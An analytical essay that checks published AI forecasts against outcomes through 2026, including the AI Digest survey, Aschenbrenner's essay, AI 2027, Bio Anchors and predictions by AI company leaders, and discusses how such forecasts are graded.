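The volunteers were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost any other group, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, with the total for the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, says she misread the question this way. She explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she probably reached her forecast of about $17 billion by multiplying the figure the organisers supplied, in which case the misreading made no difference.

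The $4.7 billion figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still well below the actual $30.4 billion. The remaining error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. The organisers had also shown respondents OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025.

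Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The contrast also looks sharper than it is because benchmark scores have a maximum and revenue does not. The volunteers expected models to still fail 38% of the tasks on Cybench, and the models failed 18%, so that forecast was also wrong by a factor of about two.

The questions about dangerous abilities used OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same. Both ratings rose within months. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological and other weapons of mass destruction would rise to high. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.49.

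A model could earn the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training make a known one. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and they were probably right. But they underestimated the second, which GPT-5.2 appears to have done. The result is open to dispute because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that this question could no longer be resolved. Any forecast about a company's rating of its own models is also partly a forecast of what the company will choose to report.

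The volunteers made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The pollster Gallup asks Americans each month what they consider the country's most important problem. The volunteers expected the share naming computers or advancing technology to reach 2%, over three times the actual share. Those who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or safety worries to draw public attention. Others may have picked a small round number. Still, people who spend much of their time thinking about AI may overestimate how much other people think about it.

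### Ranges that were too narrow

A few days before the AI Digest survey opened, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who works on AI, published a quiz for readers of his website. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people with firm opinions about AI's future often express them too vaguely to be proved wrong. The quiz had about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers gave the probability of an event for half of the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

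One question asked what percentage of human participants the best widely available AI system would beat in a recognised programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that at most half of the readers' ranges could turn out to be right, whatever the answer. For example, a range of 50% to 70% and a range of 90% to 99% cannot both contain the answer. If readers were well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges would be right over many questions. Readers who were unsure could have entered 0% to 100%, which was certain to be right.

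Carlini found the same overconfidence across the quiz. He worried about both people who were sure AGI was coming and people who were sure language models would never be useful. His method can reveal overconfidence in the group years before anyone knows the answers, but it cannot identify which readers gave reasonable ranges. Some of the disagreement may also have come from readers interpreting the questions differently. He promised to email readers every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their predictions were holding up, but no overall scores appear to be public.

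The AI Digest volunteers did better. They could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, and just over a third gave a valid one. Epoch AI published the results for each question. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. The volunteers were forecasting only a year ahead, and the organisers had given them background on every question. Those who gave ranges may also have been more practised forecasters than the rest.

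All 111 revenue ranges are forecasts of the same outcome, so one surprising year could have made many usually well-calibrated people miss. At least half of the ranges on the programming question will miss whatever the answer is, so Carlini's result doesn't depend on a surprise.

### The 2026 survey

The organisers repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions run to the end of December, so full results are not yet available, but Cotra's own forecasts give an early sign of how hard the year has been to predict. In mid-January she expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by December, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. In February, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. She had also expected a top score of about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but Todd reports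 that it reached 94% by September.

Her revenue forecast for the same three companies was $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them by July, though part of that total depends on accounting. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the payment, while Anthropic records the full price.

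Cotra had also predicted that AI would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. By the summer she thought this prediction was clearly wrong, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she concluded that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in 2025. If she had lowered her 2026 forecasts to correct for that, they would have been even further off. A year of faster progress should also favour respondents who expect human-level AI early, so the near-tie between the two groups may not last.

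### Why volunteers cannot stand for insiders

The organisers asked respondents how many years they had worked on or studied AI, but the published background questions do not cover employers. Some respondents may have worked at leading AI companies, but nobody can separate their scores from those of students or newsletter readers. Several well-known researchers shared their forecasts publicly, and Binksmith and colleagues think some of the researchers' followers may then have taken part. If those followers copied what they had read, their agreement with the researchers adds little evidence.

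The volunteers' results therefore can't show whether insiders make privileged forecasts. But the o3 announcement gives a rough idea of how much inside knowledge could help. An OpenAI employee who had seen the model's FrontierMath score in early December 2024 would have had information that soon raised the median forecast by about 40 points. That advantage would have been very large but would have lasted only until the announcement a few weeks later.

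## Published scenarios checked against events

The best-known forecasts by people who have worked inside an AI company are essays and stories. Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a scenario called *AI 2027*, both used to work at OpenAI and published long, dated accounts of what they expected. Readers can hold them to what they wrote, which they can't do with anonymous survey volunteers. But the two men chose their own questions and rarely attached probabilities, so people who grade the forecasts against the same events can reach different verdicts.

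### The sum behind "AGI by 2027"

Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used to train the leading model to grow by two or three orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2027. He expected better algorithms to add one to three more, with two (half an order a year) as his best guess. That makes three to six in total, and he settled on about five. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken 4.5 to 6, so he expected a second jump of roughly the same size, from GPT-4, which he compared to a "smart high-schooler", to a model comparable to an expert with a PhD.

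At the low end of his range, the second jump would be only half to two-thirds as large as the first, and the analogy would no longer support a prediction of AGI.

The sum leaves out the gains from "unhobbling" a model, such as by giving it tools. His evidence included a METR test of the same underlying GPT-4 model at different stages, on the same kind of tasks. The raw model solved 5% of the tasks, rising to 20% after the further training done before its release, and nearly 40% with better training and tools.

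He thought unhobbling would turn chatbots into agents that could work alone for weeks. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, or pieces of words, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens, 10,000 times as many, would correspond to months. If language models behaved like programs that play the board game Hex, that increase would help about as much as 1,000 times more training.

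Aschenbrenner also named ways the forecast could fail. Developers might run out of text to train on, unhobbling might stop at "expert chatbots", or the long trends might break. He gave no probability for AGI by 2027. He called it "strikingly plausible", which could mean 20%, but also wrote that "we are on course" for it, which suggests more than 50%.

### Four sets of grades

Nathan Delisle published an audit of the essay in June 2025 that covered only quantities. Harris (2026) assessed the whole essay in *How did Leopold do?*, published in March 2026. Harris wrote the prompts, had Anthropic's Claude do most of the analysis, and used Google's Gemini to look for faults. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) judged the essay against events up to 21 May 2026. *A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) was published that June. Its author wrote it with substantial help from Claude and also runs a website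 that tracks the essay's predictions.

| Prediction | Delisle | Harris | *A Two-Year Scorecard* | Dubach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing and algorithms | Roughly on pace | Investment and algorithms ahead | On track | Broadly supported |
| AI revenue | Several months behind | Somewhat behind | Behind, but not graded | Not graded |
| Open models fall behind | Not graded | Missed | Wrong | Evidence against |
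| Rivalry with China | Not graded | Mostly right | Not graded | Wrong about how China would compete |
| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Behind, deadline not reached | Open | No sign so far, deadline not reached |
| AGI by 2027 | Not graded | Unresolved | Open | Open |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The scorecard's verdict relied on Delisle's audit, so it doesn't count as a second check. Delisle's figures were also very uncertain, because companies had stopped publishing the computing power behind their models. In mid-2025 xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above Aschenbrenner's line, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half of an order below it. Algorithmic gains of anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 orders a year seemed plausible. Over four years that is 0.8 to 3.2 orders, a wider range than Aschenbrenner's,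 so the evidence could hardly have contradicted his forecast.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) describes a reading group that was underwhelmed by GPT-4.5, a larger model, but impressed by models that reason at length. The reviewer asks whether a big jump in ability that came entirely from unhobbling would vindicate Aschenbrenner. It would vindicate his date but not support his calculation, which treats growth in training as a predictable source of ability and unhobbling as an extra he couldn't quantify.

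Whether Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast came true depends on whether it is applied to the whole industry or to a single company. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to double every six months and reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March, Harris put the best figure at $60 billion. A reader objected that this was not bad, since it was less than a factor of two short with months to go, and Harris softened the wording. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion, so the forecast came true almost exactly on time for the industry as a whole. Delisle had read it as a forecast for a single company. On that reading, Anthropic was still about six months behind the forecast in September, when Todd puts its revenue at about $65 billion.

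On China, the graders disagreed about what deserves partial credit. Aschenbrenner had warned that China would steal the leading companies' secrets and race to build AGI. Harris credits him with most of the specifics, including espionage and growing competition. Dubach gives more weight to how Chinese companies narrowed the gap. They read published papers and worked out American methods for themselves, which better security at American companies would not have stopped. One of Harris's readers saw no arms race at all. Another pointed out that the Chinese government had delayed its own companies' purchases of Nvidia chips, which a country racing to AGI would be unlikely to do.

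The scorecard's only "wrong" is for the prediction that freely available models would fade. According to the scorecard's author, these models were three to six months behind the best private ones in June 2026. A reader replied that they were still far behind and that investors clearly thought the leaders had an advantage worth paying for. The author kept the grade but conceded that "fade" and "no durable advantage" are different claims. He had graded the broader claim because the essay's case for treating AI models as state secrets depends on it.

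Half of the scorecard's eight predictions have no verdict yet. Two are "open", meaning the evidence is mixed and the deadline has not passed, and two are "pending", meaning there is no relevant evidence. The scorecard's author promises to mark the essay's central forecast, AGI by 2027, as wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, but has not yet defined "meaningful". Unless someone defines it first, people could still dispute the verdict because they disagree about what the word means.

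### Technical hits and political misses

Dubach separates the essay's technical forecasts from its political ones and finds that most of the technical ones held up. He discusses seven technical calls:

- models would gain from more time to think;
- GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, would soon become too easy;
- electricity would limit the building of data centres;
- natural gas would supply much of it;
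- Gulf states would become a site for American AI computing;
- the market for AI chips would reach the size that the chipmaker AMD forecast;
- the link between computing and ability would hold.

Some of these predictions deserve little credit. Aschenbrenner described the Gulf data centres as something America should avoid, and the chip figure was AMD's own forecast, which AMD later repeated. The GPQA benchmark did become too easy, with scores rising from 60% to 94% in about two years, but "the next generation or two" is a loose deadline. Dubach also concedes that anyone who read specialist newsletters and investor presentations could have worked out most of these predictions, but he credits Aschenbrenner with combining them into one story with dates.

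The prediction about thinking time is the strongest candidate for special insight, but also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024, three months after the essay appeared. Dubach counts this as real foresight because the approach was not yet the consensus inside AI companies. But OpenAI's researchers were presumably already working on o1 before April 2024, while Aschenbrenner was still at the company. He says he used no secret information beyond gossip, and his argument from board games was public. Outsiders can't tell how much his time at OpenAI helped.

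Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been much less accurate. By May 2026 the leading companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not spent trillions on one, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. Export controls on chips had loosened. Some of these items were recommendations as well as forecasts, and an ignored recommendation is not a failed prediction. Others have deadlines of 2028 or the end of the decade. Even so, he expected governments to move steadily towards central control as AI improved, and for two years they mostly did not.

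### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described the coming years month by month, with numbers. In it, the models of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, take over the company's programming early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence, AI far better than any human, by the end of that year. The story then splits into a version in which developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. Its stated aim was "predictive accuracy".

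They later compared events with the story by estimating a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. In its simplest form:

pace = actual gain ÷ gain in the scenario over the same period

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% when the scenario appeared to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best actual score was 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace.

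A grader can also compare how long each step took with how long it took in the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. The scenario's leading company went from that value to $500 billion by June, in about two months. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

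In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight because their main uncertainty was how much ability it would produce. They therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

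In the scenario, the takeoff, the period in which AI improves itself from automated programming to superintelligence, lasts all of 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from about December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

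The estimated pace has since risen. A note added to the February grading gives a preliminary figure of 75% for July 2026. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, put the pace at 70% to 90% in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

This rise does not necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the August estimate used a different set of predictions. The authors dropped their predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench forecast with its pace of 0.19, which would raise the average. They also dropped predictions about computing for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, and this would probably lower the average. They had good reason to remove old predictions from a measure of current pace, but the February and August figures are not directly comparable.

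METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level their scenario does not reach until five months later.

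Other writers doubted how much this implied. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites two economists who found that extra spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models completed real tasks that took people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstates the length of task that AI can do at work by a factor of more than 100. The scenario based its numbers on METR's tasks and warned that real work might be harder, so the comparison is not entirely fair to its forecast, but it does cast doubt on the step from those tasks to automated research.

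### Authors who grade themselves

People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be generous, and grading a story leaves them plenty of room to be. For example, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model in which AI overtakes the best programmers in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. They reported both numbers, but a reader who saw only the first would think the forecast had been almost exactly right.

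They judged predictions without numbers more loosely. They had written that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They called this correct in spirit because agents were working more independently, although they didn't think people used those programs for it especially often. They did mark one prediction as easy because it was already true at publication. They also admitted that the race between American companies was closer than they had expected, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine.

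Their method lowered their score in other places. In February they chose the lower of the available averages. They also reported a very low pace of progress for the speed-up AI gives to software research, largely because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. METR's trial in which programmers were slower with AI came out after they wrote the scenario, and they then decided that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they thought. This meant that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally believed it was at the start of the year. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that a score of 17% was due more to this revision than to slow growth. Elsewhere the AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh.

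*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outsider, was more favorable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. The scenario was then six months old, so covering five months of its story is a pace of about 83%. Todd, grading many forecasts in October 2026, ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. He noted that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, much less than Anthropic's actual figure. But he took his estimate of the overall pace, 70% to 90%, from the scenario's authors, so his ranking is only partly independent.

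None of this suggests that the authors inflated their score. The greater problem is that no one set the categories, weights and starting points in April 2025, so each later choice could move the result by 10 or 20 points in either direction. Even a grader with no stake in the scenario would have to make the same choices.

A slow pace also counts less against the scenario because it was faster than most of its authors expected. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but it was not their median. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, every later year a smaller one and earlier years almost none still thinks the event will probably happen after 2027. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to his co-author Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". If events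 moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin almost exactly when Kokotajlo expected.

In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April Kokotajlo had moved his to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November both men thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance a little under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. An outsider who deferred to this team would have planned for quite different dates in February and November, although forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives.

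### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote during a weekend workshop in 2021. It describes the next five years, one year at a time. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and he did not join OpenAI until 2022, so any foresight in the scenario came from an outsider.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) lists the predictions he got right. He predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents that work in groups. He expected AI revenue to be high enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and he correctly estimated the size of the largest run in 2024. He also foresaw that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would control what they said.

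Kokotajlo's forecasts about society were much less accurate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, and AI that could change people's political opinions. The internet did not divide this way, and he has said that propaganda increased less than he feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

Nardo argues that this is a general pattern. People who took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously could foresee technical progress even when it sounded like science fiction. Politics, the economy and culture offer few such lines, and they will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Nobody can use a graph to predict how Democrats will come to think about the danger from AI, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. If Nardo is right, a good record of predicting capabilities is weak evidence that someone can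 predict these political, economic and cultural developments, which are becoming more important.

*AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Chinese companies still compete with one another. In August the AI Futures Project said its "biggest predictive error" was about public attention to AI. The survey question it had chosen to measure attention showed no increase, though the group thought AI had become a more prominent subject and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. Volunteers in the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake about public concern. Lifland helped run that survey and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the two groups are connected.

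The evidence for a gap between technical and political accuracy is fairly consistent, but it comes from a few documents by people who know one another, and mostly from lists compiled after the events. It also doesn't show that AI forecasters are worse at predicting politics than anyone else, because politics may be hard for everyone to predict. Testing that would require giving AI forecasters and political forecasters the same political questions in advance.

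If these forecasters' technical success came from better judgement in general, their political forecasts should have been somewhat better too. Their record looks more like that of people who found a few reliable trends and were bold enough to extrapolate them. That was valuable in 2021, when most experts didn't do it, but others can copy the approach.

### Bio Anchors: a good method and a late date

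A forecast based on trends can still get the date wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later came third in the AI Digest survey, published a report known as Bio Anchors. She asked how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and when developers could afford it. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she took a weighted average of five guesses, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. To estimate when developers could afford it, she projected spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

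In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, with seeing that progress would come mainly from more computing power, which many of her critics doubted. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close to what happened, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%.

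Differences in an annual rate compound. If a given amount of computing can do 30% more work each year, it can do about 14 times as much after ten years. At 200% more each year, it can do about 59,000 times as much.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which measured how quickly researchers reduced the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She suspected that progress on such a narrow, well-defined task would be faster than progress towards human-level AI, so she lowered the figure. Later research found that improvement had instead been slower on that task, because it was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

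Cotra and Aschenbrenner used much the same method. Both added growth in computing to improvement in algorithms and estimated when the total would be enough. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, close to Epoch AI's later figure, while Cotra's estimate of 30% a year is only about a ninth of an order of magnitude. They also disagreed about how much would be enough. Cotra based her estimate partly on the human brain, while Aschenbrenner compared AI systems with schoolchildren. Because of these differences, their forecasts were more than 20 years apart.

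Alexander judges Cotra's date for AGI to be about 20 years too late, based on what forecasters now expect. He also helped write a scenario with a much earlier date. Cotra's figure for algorithms has proved wrong, but AGI has not arrived, so her date cannot yet be checked against events. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

### What a story can show

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. A story with 20 independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of being right about all of them. One error or one striking success in a scenario therefore proves very little.

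A story shows how its parts depend on one another, which a bare "30% by 2027" does not. Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's story to a series circuit, in which one failed component breaks the whole. For the story to hold, AGI has to arrive soon, it has to decide which country is militarily dominant, and engineers have to be able to control it. There is no urgent case for a government project if AGI comes late, and if engineers can't control it, the project would give the state something dangerous that it couldn't manage. A story can also show the order in which its author expects things to happen, so readers can notice early if events take a different course.

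Unlike a story, a stated probability shows how surprised a forecaster should be by what happens. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive of the team's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is correct, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. By the same estimate, the story from 2025 placed this acceleration only five months too late.

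The story was not necessarily the better forecast. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, and the model's error would be small. The story included no number that could have been scored as wrong. The 4% figure was useful because it gave the team evidence that something in their model was probably wrong, and they began looking for the cause.

Since August, the team's probabilities have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow AI down, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast dates were right.

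## Predictions by AI company leaders and staff

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI when they published their forecasts. Leaders and staff at the top AI companies still see unreleased models, unpublished results and next year's budget, so if anyone has special insight into AI progress, they should. Most of their predictions appear in interviews and short posts and are too vague to grade, but a few name an event and a date that has now passed.

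### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code". He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took "the code" in the first prediction to mean all the code that anyone produces.

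On that reading, the prediction failed. The six months ran out in September 2025. Nobody counts the world's code, but the large companies that had published a figure were nowhere near 90%. Google had put its share at more than 25% in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere*, and Microsoft reported 30% the following April. A year after Amodei spoke, some analysts put the figure for all code at between 40% and 60%, according to Verdict's *Is ‘nearly right’ AI generated code becoming an enterprise business risk?*

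The prediction looks better if it applies only to Anthropic. Later in 2025 Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, though critics disputed even that. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said the share was "pretty much 100%". In February another executive, Mike Krieger, said it was "effectively 100%" for most products, as ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* reports. But Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was about 80% of the code added to its products, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code*.

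These figures may not measure the same thing, and Krieger left out some products. If the figures are comparable, Anthropic's managers overstated how much code AI was already writing at their own company, much as the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. If Cherny was right, the prediction came true at Anthropic about four months late. If the May figure is the better measure, the prediction still had not come true eight months after its deadline.

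Whether Amodei's prediction came true also depends on what counts as code. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked it "False in the relevant sense" and declined to count lines, because a short script can generate any number of them. A reader replied that Amodei could naturally have meant lines. The reader added that he had been talking about jobs, which suggests economically useful code, and thought he was probably wrong either way.

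### Agents at work and AI smarter than anyone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. A single agent doing useful work for one company might satisfy the first half, but the evidence is mostly against the second. According to the Observer, AI web browsers struggled to attract users and a shopping tool that OpenAI tested with Walmart disappointed, although agents did very well at coding and research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, cites a December test in which AI could do only 2.5% of a set of online jobs.

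In an August 2026 interview, reported in Czech by SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, Altman conceded that the whole field, including OpenAI, had been too aggressive in estimating how quickly AI would change the economy. He had expected the world to change soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but people kept buying from the same firms and using the same tools. He mostly blamed a lack of good products, and admitted that he still sorts his email by hand. He did not say how much OpenAI had changed its estimates.

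Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in 2024 that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata grades this as mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI was far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. In 2025 Musk predicted digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", for that year or "next year for sure", which sets the deadline at 31 December 2026. Someone who makes the same prediction every year will eventually be right, so a grader has to count the earlier attempts. Musk also promised a million robotaxis for 2020.

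Some staff have made predictions that are easier to score. Aidan McLau of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about nine months after McLau's deadline.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's time horizon reached about 16 hours at a 50% success rate in May 2026. At 80% it was only about three hours. Schrittwieser's prediction did not specify a success rate; it was right at 50% and wrong at 80%. Marcus argues that 50% is a low bar because unreliability is the main weakness of these systems.

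### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a public target in October 2025, when Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

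The published measurements do not test this definition directly. Most show how much researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help. The longest tasks for which OpenAI reported success rates would take a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days. People had stepped in at least once in over half of those that succeeded. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

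In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report estimated how often agents succeed on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

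In October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. If the rate kept falling in that proportion, agents working without help would complete about one in five tasks that take three working days. This is a rough extrapolation from two figures. Ramez Naam's article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds a reason not to expect rapid change. From June to October, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies.

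The November figures do not contradict the September declaration, because interns work under supervision. Researchers at OpenAI also value the agents highly. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model. But the definition includes no success rate, so a system could meet it whether it completes one in five three-day tasks or nearly all of them. OpenAI would have stronger evidence of foresight if it had named a rate in October 2025 and let someone else check the result.

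The 2028 goal will need an even clearer test, since a "legitimate" researcher would presumably come up with ideas. Researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Some of those working on the early stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One staff member had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

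### Forecasts that are still open

The best-known forecasts by company leaders concern AGI or something close to it, and their deadlines have not passed.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster expects | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might" do all of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months | January 2027 |
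| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, 2025 | A 50% chance of AGI within three years | 2028 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI in "probably like 3-5 years" | 2030 |

Hassabis suggested testing for AGI by asking whether a system can invent scientific hypotheses, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Such a proof would not pass Hassabis's test, because a person came up with that hypothesis in the nineteenth century. The AI Forecast Ledger lists another forecast by Hassabis, of AGI in five to ten years, so even one person's forecast can change from one occasion to another.

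The proof is more relevant to Anthropic's forecast, which requires Nobel-level ability in mathematics among other subjects. The forecast also requires a system that can do long tasks alone, use everything a person can use on a computer, and interact with the physical world. Anyone grading it will have to decide whether exceptional ability in one field makes up for gaps elsewhere. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says Anthropic is the only AI company its author knows of with an official date for AGI, and explains why the author doubts the forecast.

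### Two audits with different verdicts

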